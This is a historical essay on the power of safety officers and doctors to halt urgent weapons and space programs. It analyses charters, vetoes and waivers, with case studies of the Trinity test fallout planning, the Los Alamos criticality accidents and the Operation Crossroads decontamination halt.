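# Safety staff and the power to stop urgent weapons and space programs

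## What stop authority is and how to test for it

Stop authority is the recognized power to halt an operation without the consent of the person in charge of it. Many industries have some form of it, but it causes the most argument in weapons and space programs that work against a deadline, because both halts and accidents are expensive there. Since the first atomic bomb test in 1945, safety officers, doctors and engineers in such programs have repeatedly foreseen hazards. Many could only advise the people who ran the program. Others had the power to stop the work but let it continue, and a few stopped it.

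A person's job title doesn't reliably show which of these situations they are in. A chief of safety may have less power over a launch than an inspector whose signature is required on a form.

### The leader, the line and the safety staff

An urgent program usually has one program leader, who is responsible for getting the weapon or mission done and normally decides whether work goes ahead. The leader may be a general, a chief designer or a civilian manager. Ministers or agency heads above the leader set the date. The line of command below the leader includes deputies, department heads, contractors, and the crews who do the fueling and firing. Orders go down this line and reports come back up it.

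The safety function is separate from line management and consists of the people whose job is to find and report hazards, such as safety officers, medical staff, quality inspectors and review panels. In *The Silent Safety Program* (1986), the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described three branches of this work at NASA. Safety staff analyze hazards and plan how to prevent accidents. Reliability engineers assess whether a component will work and how serious its failure would be. Quality assurance staff check procedures and inspections. A person can do any of these jobs well without having a say in whether a rocket launches.

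A person with an advisory role can warn and recommend, but someone else makes the decision. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground in 1967, Congress passed a law creating an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which "shall advise the Administrator with respect to the hazards of proposed operations". NASA's administrator can still go ahead with an operation even if the panel's warning is early, unanimous and correct.

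### Four powers in one test firing

Suppose a team plans to fire a new rocket engine on a test stand on Friday, with a minister watching. Forty minutes before ignition, the pressure reading in an oxidizer line begins to fall. The cause could be a leak or a bad gauge.

If a safety officer can only warn, the test director can listen to her concern about a gauge reading, decide that the gauge is faulty and carry on without breaking any rule.

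Suppose a site doctor can order people out of danger and sends two technicians away from the stand. The technicians are safer, but the firing goes ahead with a smaller crew or with two replacements. If nobody else can do their job, the doctor's order will stop the work, but only because the program is short of technicians.

An inspector may be able to prevent ignition by withholding a required signature, because the crew may not open the valves while her line on the firing sheet is blank. She loses this power once she signs. If she signed at noon and the pressure fell at two, she has nothing left to withhold. Someone may also be able to grant the director a waiver, which is written permission to proceed although a safety requirement is not met. The harder the waiver is to get, the more the inspector's signature matters. If the director can write the waiver himself, her signature is a formality.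 It matters more if the waiver must come from a technical authority, NASA's term for an engineering or safety official outside the program's chain of command who owns the requirements and must approve departures from them. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, from about 2007, a technical authority's ruling on its own requirements was binding on the program, whose managers could accept it or ask for a review higher up.

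Finally, someone may be able to halt the operation, which is the fullest form of stop authority. For example, a safety officer calls a hold with three minutes left in the count and every signature in place. The crew stops because it recognizes the call, and the director cannot restart the count alone. A veto is the form of stop authority in which one refusal is enough to prevent a decision to proceed. An inspector has a veto if the director cannot override or bypass her refusal. If it takes three objections out of five to block a firing, no single reviewer has a veto.

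People inside one agency can confuse the power to dissent with the power to stop work, and NASA once trained its staff on the difference. According to the slides of NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a technical authority's formal dissent did not by itself stop a project. The manager could go ahead "at risk" while the dispute went up the hierarchy, provided that the next level knew. The chief of safety and mission assurance had a separate power to "suspend any operation or project activity" in an extreme case.

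A rough test of stop authority is whether work stops when the leader says go, the safety officer says no, and neither appeals to anyone else. If the work proceeds, the safety officer is only an adviser.

### Why the leader might keep the decision

The main argument is about responsibility. If the engine explodes, the minister will want an explanation from the director, and the safety staff's approval will not be a good one. Under the space flight management rules that NASA (2024) kept in force until December 2025, the program manager was "ultimately responsible" for safe conduct as well as for cost and schedule, and having technical authorities did not reduce that responsibility. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, likewise held that the line organization is responsible for safety. When a director and an inspector share the decision, the director may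 proceed, trusting the inspector to catch any real problem, while the inspector may sign, trusting that the director knows the engine.

The leader also sees the effects of delay, some of which are hazards too. A hold on the test stand leaves oxidizer in a line that may be leaking, and draining it sends people back to the stand. In a war, a weapon that arrives a month late may lead to more deaths than a bad test would have. Somebody has to weigh the risks of delay against the risks of going ahead, and a safety officer may see only the risks of going ahead.

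An officer whose refusals are final will probably refuse too often, because refusing is safer for the officer's career. Investigators will blame an officer who lets a bad firing go ahead, but hardly anyone will notice when an officer needlessly blocks a good one. In *A Silent Safety Program*, Goodin (2006) argued from NASA's Kennedy Space Center that safety staff should act as a program's devil's advocate, "barking on every occasion" to force a critical review. That is a reasonable way to give advice, but if every objection were a veto, the program would never fly anything.

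The United Steelworkers union defends stop authority as a worker's right that must be free from retaliation, but treats it as a backstop for when better ways of removing or controlling a hazard have failed (USW, 2022). Support for a single owner also persists. In *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) called for faster decisions and "clear ownership" at NASA, while asking for proposals that would preserve the technical authorities' independence.

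### Why someone else might need the power to stop

All of this assumes a leader who knows the facts and weighs hazard against delay fairly, but neither assumption is safe in an urgent program.

Superiors judge the director on meeting dates. A missed date is certain and public, while a hazard usually does not cause an accident. Suppose the director accepts a one-in-fifty chance of an explosion at each of twenty firings. The chance of completing all twenty without one is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about two in three. Most directors who take that risk will therefore see no explosion, and may well conclude that the inspectors were too cautious.

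The leader learns the facts from subordinates who have their own deadlines to meet. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, NASA's head of space flight, Jesse Moore, left a flight review believing that a higher test pressure would reduce or end the erosion of seals in the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission found that engineers had by then used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints, and that all four had eroded. The commissioners did not think anyone had tried to deceive Moore.

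After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the investigating board wanted to take some decisions away from the shuttle program. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal. The board favored an independent technical authority with "complete control" over requirements and waivers, and NASA repeated that passage in its own review of the findings.

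A separate officer who reads the same filtered reports as the director is no better informed, so giving that officer a veto only adds a second person who can be wrong. For independent rank to help much, the officer also needs independent information.

An officer and a director can have the same data and sincerely disagree about whether to stop. Suppose a week's delay to find the leak would cost $2 million and remove the hazard, while an explosion would cost $400 million. Stopping is then worth the money whenever the chance of an explosion is above 2/400, or 0.5%. An officer who bears none of the cost of delay will stop at any chance at all. A director who bears the full cost of delay, but expects to bear only a quarter of the cost of an explosion, will carry on until the chance reaches 2%.

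Whether a needless stop is worse than a failure to stop depends on the stakes. A program can usually recover from a needless stop, but deaths cannot be undone. This favors a separate power to stop work where the hazard is grave and a week's delay would do little harm. The balance is less clear where a week's delay would itself lead to deaths. Leaders of urgent programs tend to believe they are in the second situation, which is one reason to be careful about letting them alone decide whether they are.

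### Nine questions to ask

A power to stop can exist on paper and still fail when someone tries to use it. The nine questions below test for most of the ways this happens. They work best when asked about one operation at a time, since a safety officer who can stop a fueling exercise may have no authority over the launch.

1. Does the charter contain a power to stop, or only a duty to advise? "Review", "recommend" and "advise" leave the decision with someone else, while "suspend" does not. A seat on the deciding body is not enough either. Under NASA's *NPD 1000.3E*, a directive on how the agency is organized, the heads of engineering, safety and medicine all sit on the Agency Program Management Council, but the chair alone decides and every other member is advisory.

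2. Does the power cover people, or the work itself? NIST, the US standards agency, recognizes a right of staff to refuse their own task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury and their supervisors have failed to remove the danger. The Energy Department's rule for its contractors, reproduced by the legal site FindLaw, is somewhat wider: workers may stop work or decline a task that poses an imminent serious hazard, when there is no time for the normal channels. Neither is much use to an engineer who thinks that next month's test has a flawed design.

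3. Does it bind the most senior person? A rule that clears the test stand has to work on the visiting minister too. Under the eCFR's *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), the full text of that Energy Department rule, the Secretary of Energy can order a contractor to stop work, and the order normally takes effect at once and stays in force while the contractor contests it. This binds the contractor's top managers. It does so from above, which is easier than binding them from below.

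4. Who holds the power, and what do they know? Jefferson Lab's *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* gives everyone at that US physics laboratory the authority to stop work when conditions appear hazardous. This puts the power close to dangers that people can see, such as a leaking line. It helps less with a hazard that shows up only in test data or in a secret design.

5. Who employs and pays them? In the early 1960s NASA had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance that depended on the human space flight program for its money. By 1963, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted, it had vanished from the organization charts. In its later rules NASA counted a technical authority's funding as independent only if nobody could use the money to influence the official's judgment or threaten the official's security.

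6. Who must prove the case? The burden of proof is the rule, written or merely assumed, on whether safety or danger must be shown before a decision. If the safety officer has to show that the engine will explode, a doubtful gauge is no reason to stop. If the director has to show that it will not, the same gauge is reason enough. Missing data helps whichever side does not carry the burden.

7. Did anyone fix the stopping rule beforehand? "No ignition below 30 bar" leaves little to argue about on the day, and "no ignition if the pressure is abnormal" leaves a great deal. A number agreed months earlier also spares the safety officer from having to face down the director in front of a minister. The price is that it will sometimes stop a firing that would have been fine.

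8. Does work stop by default? Under the Energy Department rule in the eCFR, nobody may work at a covered site without an approved safety program, so a contractor who submits nothing cannot start. But a program that officials have neither approved nor rejected counts as approved after 90 days. Official silence then lets the work begin.

9. How can someone overrule an objection, and does the work wait in the meantime? Under the rules that NASA had in force until December 2025, a dissent could go all the way up to the administrator, but the manager could proceed at risk while it did so. For an engine that burns for eight minutes, an appeal that takes a week comes too late. The Energy Department rule also allows a national defense variance, which is relief from a safety standard "to avoid serious impairment of a national defense mission". That is the very ground on which an urgent weapons program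 would ask for it. The power to grant a variance lies with an under secretary of the department, so the contractor at least has to ask.

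## Reading the charter: safety staff at the Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, exploded its first nuclear device in the New Mexico desert. General Leslie Groves ran the project for the Army. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb. He chose the Harvard physicist Kenneth Bainbridge to direct the test, known as Trinity. The scientists wanted a test because the plutonium bomb went so far beyond their experiments. Bainbridge recalled in *Trinity* (1976) that they also feared a dud dropped on enemy territory would lose the advantage of surprise and give the enemy a large amount of plutonium.

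Bainbridge's official account of the test contains rules for two groups that might have delayed it: the medical group and the four people who would decide on the firing.

### The doctors and the four voters

Louis Hempelmann, the physician in charge of health at Los Alamos, wrote the medical group's charter in June. He wrote in *Health and Monitoring Organization and Preparations* that the group would "act in an advisory capacity" and avoid giving direct orders "except in cases of emergency". Its job was to anticipate dangers, provide ways to detect them and notify the "proper authorities". The test director would "confirm or deny" hazardous activities to the scientific staff. If a town was in danger, Army intelligence officers would evacuate it on the doctors' advice.

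Even the exposure limit was only advice. Hempelmann recommended that nobody willingly take more than 5 roentgens at one time. The roentgen, then the usual unit of exposure to X-rays and gamma rays, measures the electric charge they release in air. Los Alamos normally limited its workers to 0.1 roentgens a day, and several hundred in a short time can kill.

The decision to fire the bomb followed a different rule. Oppenheimer, Bainbridge, the chief meteorologist Jack Hubbard and Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell, were to meet in a shelter 10,000 yards south of the bomb. They would decide half an hour before the set time whether to go ahead. Bainbridge wrote that "one dissenting vote was sufficient to call off the shot."

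| | Medical group | Firing decision |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Hempelmann and his staff | Oppenheimer, Farrell, Hubbard, Bainbridge |
| Power | To advise, and to give orders in an emergency | To call off the shot |
| What it covered | People's exposure to radiation | The explosion itself |
| Who had the last word | The test director, on hazardous work | Any one of the four who refused |

On paper, each of the four had a veto. None of the doctors did, not even Hempelmann, who was in the south shelter that morning. His concerns could affect the decision mainly through Hubbard, who had spent much of the previous week discussing winds with the doctors.

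The emergency clause gave the doctors some limited power, as events at the north shelter show. Soon after the explosion, Captain Barnett, the medical officer there, reported 2 R per hour about 100 yards away and asked permission to evacuate. Colonel Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's chief medical officer, granted it. The alarm was largely false, because a meter had a faulty zero setting, and nobody's film badge recorded more than 0.1 R. But even a justified alarm could only have led to an evacuation after the bomb had gone off.

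Warren probably did not also have a veto over the test, although a list of duties dated 15 July gives him "final clearance on all plans". Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1947) printed the list with the group's diary, which suggests that his clearance did not extend to the test itself. On 12 July the doctors went to a meeting with Farrell, Oppenheimer and Bainbridge to get clearance for their own medical program, and learned there of the decision to fire on 16 July if possible, "because of other reasons". Warren's clearance most likely covered the monitoring and evacuation plans. A doctor who found those plans inadequate could ask for better ones, but that would not change the test date.

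### The fallout warning

Fallout is radioactive dust that comes down after a nuclear explosion. A bomb that goes off near the ground sucks up soil, and radioactive material from the bomb sticks to it. The heavier grains land nearby, while finer ones can drift with the wind for hours or days.

Until a few weeks before the test, the planners considered fallout a minor problem, according to *The Trinity Test*, part of a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They had some warning from a rehearsal on 7 May, when they blew up 108 tons of conventional explosive laced with dissolved reactor fuel. Earlier experiments had suggested that about 10% of the radioactivity would stay in the soil near the explosion, but only 2% did, and most of the rest went up in the cloud.

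In mid-June two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned Bainbridge of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation. They estimated that a person there might receive about 22 R in the hours after the shot, or 220 times a worker's daily limit. To keep the dust down, they suggested covering the ground with crushed rock, concrete slurry and a film of oil. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified records, Hirschfelder later recalled that "very few people believed us".

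Hirschfelder had calculated that dust falling from 10,000 feet might expose towns 30 miles away to 7 R per hour. Hempelmann thought the assumptions pessimistic because the cloud would probably rise higher and spread more thinly, and it might miss the towns altogether. He still included the danger in his plan and wrote that the possibility "cannot be excluded". Historians disagree about whether he and his deputy, Captain James Nolan, played the danger down in their joint reply to the two scientists. Oppenheimer was more confident, writing about three weeks before the test that even on extreme assumptions no community would receive "lethal or serious doses", as the Los Alamos historian Alan Carr noted in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021).

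### What Groves allowed

Nolan had been a surgeon and obstetrician at the Los Alamos hospital before he took charge of safety monitoring for the test. In June he brought the plan to Groves at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee. Nolan later said that Groves kept him waiting, read the report and asked whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", meaning someone who wrote scare stories for William Randolph Hearst's newspapers. Groves seemed "genuinely sore" at him for raising the subject. Groves approved the plan only after Warren stepped in.

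Nolan is the only source for this story, and he told it years later, but it fits the charter. The charter gave him a duty to notify the proper authorities, and he did. It did not stop the authority he notified from being annoyed, and a more senior doctor had to step in to get the report a second hearing.

The doctors got substantial support for monitoring and evacuation. Monitors with instruments would follow the cloud by car. Major T. O. Palmer would stand by with 140 enlisted men, a fleet of vehicles, and enough tents and food for 450 people for two days. The Army wrote a press release in advance, blaming any evacuation on gas shells in an exploding ammunition dump. By 15 July the doctors had also settled that Joseph Hoffman, the head of town monitoring, was the "only person with authority to give orders for evacuation", and that Palmer would act on his request.

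A member of the safety staff therefore held real power at Trinity, over soldiers as well as civilians. This was the power to move ranchers after the explosion, and using it depended on finding them, measuring the radiation and getting a message through in time.

### How much radiation would justify an evacuation

Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved a threshold for the townspeople. The Army would evacuate them if their total dose was likely to reach 60 to 100 R. Dividing by the workers' daily limit gives

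60 ÷ 0.1 = 600 and 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000.

The threshold of 60 to 100 R was therefore 600 to 1,000 times the daily limit for workers. The National Security Archive mistakenly puts it at about 50 times the daily limit, which is roughly the right multiple of the limit for two weeks. A worker could receive 1.4 R in that time, and the threshold was about 43 to 71 times as much. It was also 12 to 20 times the 5 R that Hempelmann advised as the most that test staff should accept at once.

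The doctors chose such a high figure because they were trying to prevent immediate radiation sickness. Hempelmann and Nolan assured Bainbridge that 68 R spread over two weeks would cause no permanent injury, and that it would take at least ten times as much to kill anyone. Radiation specialists were not yet thinking much about cancers that might appear decades later. The threshold also did not cover radioactive material that people might breathe in or swallow.

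On 14 July, two days before the test, Warren and Hempelmann set the two-week limit at 75 R. They also raised the highest acceptable reading to 15 R per hour, though Warren had earlier said he would begin to worry at 10. They already knew that the winds would be slow and variable, and that they might have to evacuate the nearest houses very thoroughly. The diary doesn't record why they raised the figure. Perhaps they had thought harder about the medical risks, or perhaps they wanted to avoid an evacuation that their superiors dreaded. Either way, the people who wrote the safety limit could loosen it that close to the test without asking anyone who lived downwind.

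### The date and the weather

Nolan's original plan assumed a fairly strong wind toward the southeast, which would carry the cloud south of the town of Carrizozo. In the last week of June, the medical group realized that it could not count on that wind because of pressure to fire as soon as possible. The group then hurried to make its monitoring plan fit any wind.

The pressure to test early came from Washington. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Groves wanted him to know whether the bomb worked. Hubbard expected nearly ideal weather on 18 or 19 July and considered 16 July only a possible date. Bainbridge wrote that the project had made commitments in Washington to fire as soon after 15 July as it could, and that it kept them by firing "at the first instant weather conditions were at all suitable".

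Groves had asked for the test to be held on 14 July, but Oppenheimer told him that the parts would not be ready before the 16th. Some of the more important experiments also needed the extra time. The test was put back two days for these reasons, although a forecast of better weather was not enough to delay it.

In 1966 an interviewer asked Hempelmann whether the doctors could have held up the test by citing serious health risks. "No," he replied. "We couldn't have stopped it in any possible way." The exchange appears in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dealing With Unknown Risks* (2021).

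Groves had serious reasons for his choices. Soldiers and civilians were still dying across Asia and the Pacific. If a late test had prolonged the war by even two days, the additional deaths would probably have outnumbered any that fallout could have caused among the few people living near the site. He also had to keep the bomb secret from Japan, and a convoy of evacuated ranchers would have attracted reporters. Twenty-five years later, Groves listed six security requirements for the test. Three concerned secrecy, and the other three were to prevent harm to project members, protect the public from fallout and plan for an emergency evacuation.

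His fear of lawsuits even helped the doctors. When he visited Los Alamos in April, he first asked about legal claims, and he wanted reliable records to contest them. That gave him a reason to pay for instruments and monitors that a general concerned only with secrecy might have refused.

These reasons are stronger for testing in July than for testing on the 16th. The Potsdam conference lasted until August, and the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima needed no full test. The recorded reason for the hurry was Truman's position in the talks, and nobody seems to have compared how much a two-day delay would weaken that position with how much it might reduce harm to people downwind. The case for secrecy also had a flaw. The CDC study reports that Groves dismissed the idea of warning residents in advance because the danger seemed modest "given the proper weather". But he kept to the 16th, giving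 up the best chance of proper weather, and still did not warn residents.

### Could Hubbard have voted no?

Hubbard was the most likely of the four voters to refuse because of fallout. Rain could wash radioactive dust out of the cloud onto a small area, and there was rain and lightning early on 16 July. The firing was due at 4:00 a.m.

Hubbard had hardly slept for two days. Groves was not one of the four, but he threatened to hang Hubbard if the weather was not suitable, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Groves had also sent another forecaster to the site a few days earlier, so he would have had an expert on hand to contradict Hubbard if Hubbard had refused. In 1970 Groves was still complaining that Hubbard "just didn't make a sound prediction" and that he himself should have sent the other forecaster sooner.

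The leaders moved the shot to 5:30. The museum calls this Hubbard's decision, while the CDC study attributes it to Groves and Oppenheimer. Both may be right, since Hubbard supplied the forecast and Groves and Oppenheimer accepted it. The rain stopped at about 4:00. At around 4:45, Hubbard told Bainbridge, who was still guarding the bomb against sabotage, that conditions at 5:30 would be "possible but not ideal". The final approval came at 5:10.

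Hubbard's forecast therefore helped to delay the test by 90 minutes. That is evidence that the leaders listened to him, but the delay was a small concession, and they had their own reasons to accept it. Bad weather threatened the cameras and the aircraft as well as the towns. If it had still been pouring at 5:00, Oppenheimer and Bainbridge might well have refused to go ahead too, in which case Hubbard's vote would not have mattered.

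The vote would have mattered if the sky had been clear enough for the experiments but the winds had been wrong for the towns. Hubbard would then have had to refuse alone, with Groves's deputy beside him, and delay the test by a day. The schedule included a slot at 4:00 a.m. on 17 July, so a refusal would not have wrecked the program. But Hubbard would have had to tell Groves that there would be no result that day because of a danger Groves only half believed in. The written rule allowed him to do that, but it is doubtful that he could have done it in practice. His power to refuse was never tested, because he judged the weather acceptable.

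In the last 45 seconds, a young chemist, Donald Hornig, stood at a switch that could still stop the test, but he was waiting for someone else's order to use it. Carr writes that the order never came.

### After the shot

The bomb exploded with a force of about 21,000 tons of TNT, several times what the scientists had thought most likely. Its cloud broke up at different heights, and much of the dust drifted northeast.

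By about 8:30 a.m. monitors east of the hamlet of Bingham, in a gorge soon known as Hot Canyon, were measuring around 20 R per hour, above the 15 R limit. Nineteen minutes later a team on the highway found 6.5 R per hour and noted that it was "getting close to the evacuation limit". Radio contact was failing, so a courier took the base camp a message that total doses might reach 90% of the permitted amount. Then the readings fell, and Hoffman ordered no evacuation.

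Meanwhile, most of the teams waiting to enter the test area had to stay out because the medical group was too busy with the towns to supervise them. This delay, caused by a shortage of staff, was the closest the doctors came to stopping any work at Trinity.

Hoffman released Palmer's soldiers at about 1:00 p.m. Later that afternoon a recording meter in Carrizozo went off its scale, and officials considered evacuating the town, which would have required recalling the soldiers first. A less sensitive instrument soon showed only 0.0015 R per hour, so no evacuation was needed.

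The next day Hempelmann and a colleague found an adobe house about a mile from the hottest part of the canyon, where an elderly couple named Ratliff lived with their grandson. The Army had missed the house when it mapped the area, so the monitors had not known to check it. The doctors decided against moving the family. They later estimated the family's exposure over two weeks at 47 R, about 33 times the workers' allowance but below the evacuation limit. The estimate left out any radioactive material they swallowed, although they drank rainwater collected from their roof and it had rained the night after the shot. Medical staff and Army agents visited the family at least seven times over the next two years and never told them why.

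Warren reported to Groves on 21 July that no house his teams had checked had received a dangerous amount of the falling dust, but that the dust had potentially been a very serious hazard across a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any similar test have at least 150 miles of empty land around it. The next day he wrote privately to Nolan, "Boy what a narrow escape," and said that a steady wind of the kind they had planned for in June would have caused "a high mortality". Warren oversaw radiation safety at the Bikini bomb tests a year later.

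If Warren was right, the weather the doctors had originally asked for might have been worse for the towns than the weather they got. A medical veto could have delayed the test until a steady wind concentrated the dust on fewer people. This is a fair reason not to assume that the doctors would have used a veto well. It is also a reason for a larger site or an earlier evacuation. The doctors could not insist on either, though either would have protected people even if the forecasts and the theory of the cloud were wrong.

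The harm remains hard to measure. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout could account for 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945. Hempelmann later conceded that a few people had probably received too much radiation, but "they couldn't prove it and we couldn't prove it".

### Two deaths from hand assembly

On 13 July, as engineers lowered the plutonium core into the Trinity bomb, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin watched the radiation readings. The surrounding explosives could reflect neutrons back into the plutonium, and enough of them would start a runaway chain reaction. Both men died within a year from experiments with the same hazard.

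The experiments measured how close a plutonium core was to sustaining a chain reaction. A physicist placed neutron-reflecting material around the core by hand and watched the instruments as the reaction grew. If a piece slipped, the assembly released a burst of radiation before anyone could step back. Both accidents involved a 6.2-kilogram core, with a reflector of tungsten carbide in Daghlian's accident on 21 August 1945 and beryllium in Slotin's on 21 May 1946. The US Atomic Energy Commission's table of *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists the cause of both as "Hand stacking reflector".

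When the two halves of the assembly fell together, Slotin stopped the reaction by knocking them apart with his hands, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. He had been leaning over the core, received the largest radiation dose of anyone in the room, and died nine days later.

The war doesn't explain Slotin's accident, which happened in peacetime, after his colleague Daghlian's death had shown what a slip could do. Japan had announced its surrender a week before even Daghlian's accident. Whatever power the safety staff had over such experiments, the laboratory's managers could have forbidden them at any time. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Los Alamos halted this kind of work only after Slotin's death.

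When the experiments resumed, the physicists ran them by remote control, at a distance from the core. An assembly could still run out of control, but the operator would not be beside it. In the laboratory's 1962 safety case, *Hazards Evaluation for the Los Alamos Critical Assembly Facility*, Geer, Koontz and colleagues wrote that safety depended on remote control and on good practice, which they defined by operating regulations and experimental plans.

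## Removing people or halting work: doctors at Bikini and Mayak

A doctor worried about radiation at a work site can remove people or try to stop the work that exposes them. Program leaders more readily let doctors remove people, because losing one worker rarely delays the job. Removal also protects people less, because the doctor acts on one person at a time, usually after a film badge or blood test shows that person has already had too much radiation, and the replacement then starts to build up a dose too.

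At Trinity the doctors could have people moved but could not stop the test. Stafford Warren, the senior doctor there, ran radiation safety for the next atomic tests, at Bikini Atoll in 1946. He had no veto at Bikini either, but the work he objected to did stop about ten days after it began in earnest.

### The underwater shot

Operation Crossroads was meant to show the US Navy what an atomic bomb would do to warships. Admiral William Blandy commanded a task force of 42,000 people, which anchored more than 90 target ships in the lagoon at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. The first shot, Able, exploded in the air on 1 July and left little lasting radioactivity. The second, Baker, went off 90 feet underwater on 25 July. It sank eight ships and drenched most of the others in radioactive spray and debris from the lagoon floor.

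Several people had predicted the contamination. In the fall of 1945, weapons experts advised against an underwater test because about half of the bomb's radioactive products would stay in the water nearby, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016). IEER's *Irradiation of Personnel During Operation Crossroads* (1983), a critical study of the official documents, points out that Blandy's own radiation staff expected "extremely serious" conditions if the column of water rose no higher than 10,000 feet. It rose about 5,500 feet. Yet nobody had to prepare for what the safety staff warned about. Berkhouse, Davis and colleagues (1984), in *Operation Crossroads*, the Defense Department's history of the tests, quote a Navy report that called the contamination "completely unexpected" and admitted that nobody had planned how to clean it up.

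The Navy had to get people back aboard the ships to inspect the damage, which was the purpose of the tests. On 27 July fireboats hosed down the destroyer *Hughes* with salt water and halved the radiation, but a second washing made no difference. Experimenters tried blasting pieces of equipment with ground corncobs, coconut shells, rice, coffee and sand. Sand worked best, but it was impractical for cleaning more than 60 ships. Stripping off the paint also worked, and the Navy began doing this on a large scale in about the first days of August. Fireboats sprayed the ships with salt water and, if necessary, lye. Once people could stay aboard for two hours, the crews scrubbed their own ships in relays.

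### What the monitors could order

Warren headed the task force's Radiological Safety Section and advised Blandy on radiation. The operation plan gave his control unit the "ultimate, complete, and vitally important responsibility of advising" the commander, but despite the strong wording, this was an advisory role. The section also had two goals that could conflict, which were to protect people from radiation and to get them back to the target area as early as possible.

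The section could forbid some actions. It marked a Blue Line on the lagoon where radiation passed 0.1 R a day, and vessels needed the section's permission to cross it. Ships were not supposed to distill lagoon water until the section declared it safe, although a captain who had to distill it earlier could do so under special monitoring.

On the contaminated ships, the monitors mostly had power over how long people stayed aboard. A monitor with a radiation meter went with a working party, steered it away from the worst spots and worked out the time limit. But the monitor's role was to advise, and the party had its own officers.

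The doctors could also have people taken off the job. Anyone whose badge showed more than 0.1 R in a day was supposed to keep away from radiation for a day or more. A person who received 10 R in a day or 60 R in two weeks had to leave the operation, but no recorded dose came near either limit. This system was weak because staff developed the film only after the wearer had received the dose, and because only about 15% of the task force ever wore a badge. On the cruiser *Salt Lake City*, about 100 people without badges worked in three two-hour shifts, with two monitors on each shift.

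The monitors did wear badges, so the rule often took safety staff off the job, leaving fewer people to watch crews that were still scrubbing. On 5 August the Medico-Legal Board, a group of doctors who advised Warren, recommended that three monitors take a day or two off. Four of the six monitors on *Salt Lake City* went over the limit between 3 and 7 August, along with twenty members of the working teams.

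### Warren's case for stopping

Only a few days before he called for a halt, Warren wrote to his wife that the work was making some headway and would probably be finished by 14 August.

Warren's memorandum to Blandy on 3 August was gloomier. The crews had about 100 acres of decks and superstructure to clean, and important ships still gave off 1 to 10 R a day after repeated washing. A person would reach the 0.1 R limit in about two hours and 24 minutes at the lower rate and about 14 minutes at the higher one. Warren recommended giving up on the worst ships and working on the cleaner and more valuable ones until 14 August.

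He chose that date because he was about to lose his staff. Many of the monitors were university scientists who had agreed to come only if they could be home for the new academic year. 350 monitors and other safety staff were due to depart on 15 August, leaving only about 24 military staff and a few civilians to cover more than 70 ships.

On 7 August Warren went further and asked for all decontamination and survey work to stop by the 15th. An Army observer, Colonel Austin Betts, reported that Blandy agreed to slow down but meant to continue "no matter how long it may take". Blandy's deputy, Admiral Thorvald Solberg, ordered crews to keep cleaning ten ships that the Navy needed for a third test. The next day Blandy asked Washington for permission to take 39 target ships out of service, because his people could not make them all safe soon.

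The officers were reluctant partly because they could not see the danger. The National Security Archive reports that Blandy and his officers did not understand how a spotless deck could still be dangerous. Monitors who visited the *Prinz Eugen*, a captured German cruiser, thought its officers were indifferent to the daily limit and suspected that some of the crew had stayed aboard overnight. Berkhouse and colleagues found nothing in the ship's log to support this suspicion, and the captain's report a few days later showed some concern for the rules. The monitors may have been wrong about the *Prinz Eugen*, but their chief made the same general complaint, that the work had grown beyond what his staff could protect.

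### Plutonium on the *Prinz Eugen*

Concern about plutonium probably persuaded Blandy in the end. Part of the plutonium in a bomb never undergoes fission, and Baker scattered it over the ships. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which cannot get through skin, but it can do serious harm if someone inhales or swallows it. The monitors had no reliable way to measure it on deck.

On 9 August Warren's staff took samples from living spaces on the *Prinz Eugen* where Geiger counter readings suggested that people could safely spend eight hours. According to the Navy's report, the samples contained alpha emitters. At a conference on 10 August, Blandy ordered the ships' crews to stop decontaminating.

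Berkhouse and colleagues doubt that anyone had measured plutonium in those samples by then, because a similar analysis for the battleship *New York* took three days. They think it more likely that the staff found beta radiation in the dust and inferred the plutonium from the usual ratio between the two in bomb debris. Results from a direct measurement of paint on the *New York* arrived on 10 August and showed about twice as much alpha activity as the ratio predicted.

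From this thin evidence, Warren drew a conclusion about the whole fleet. He cabled on 13 August that the inner compartments of all the target ships were "highly contaminated by alphas". When a laboratory later tested 31 samples from 23 ships, it found alpha radiation in every sample, but mostly at low levels. By 15 August his staff had tested urine from 2,600 people, and the surviving records show no sign of plutonium in it, though the instruments could easily have missed small amounts. Berkhouse and colleagues still call the halt "prudent and conservative", which seems fair, since nobody knew at the time how much plutonium there was or how much a crew could tolerate.

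Blandy could respond to Warren's worries about gamma radiation without stopping the work, by shortening a shift, swapping a crew or asking for more monitors. But if neither the badges nor the meters could detect plutonium, the doctors could not tell who had received too much or how long anyone could safely stay. Blandy then had no way to decide whom to remove, so he had to stop the work or continue without knowing what it was doing to his crews.

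Warren had other advantages that Hempelmann had lacked at Trinity. He had a place on the commander's staff, and the war was over. Most of the target ships were surplus or captured, and Blandy could have them towed to cleaner water at Kwajalein Atoll and deal with them later. Groves also still feared lawsuits. In a record that IEER quotes, a colonel reported that Groves was "very much afraid of claims" from people who had taken part.

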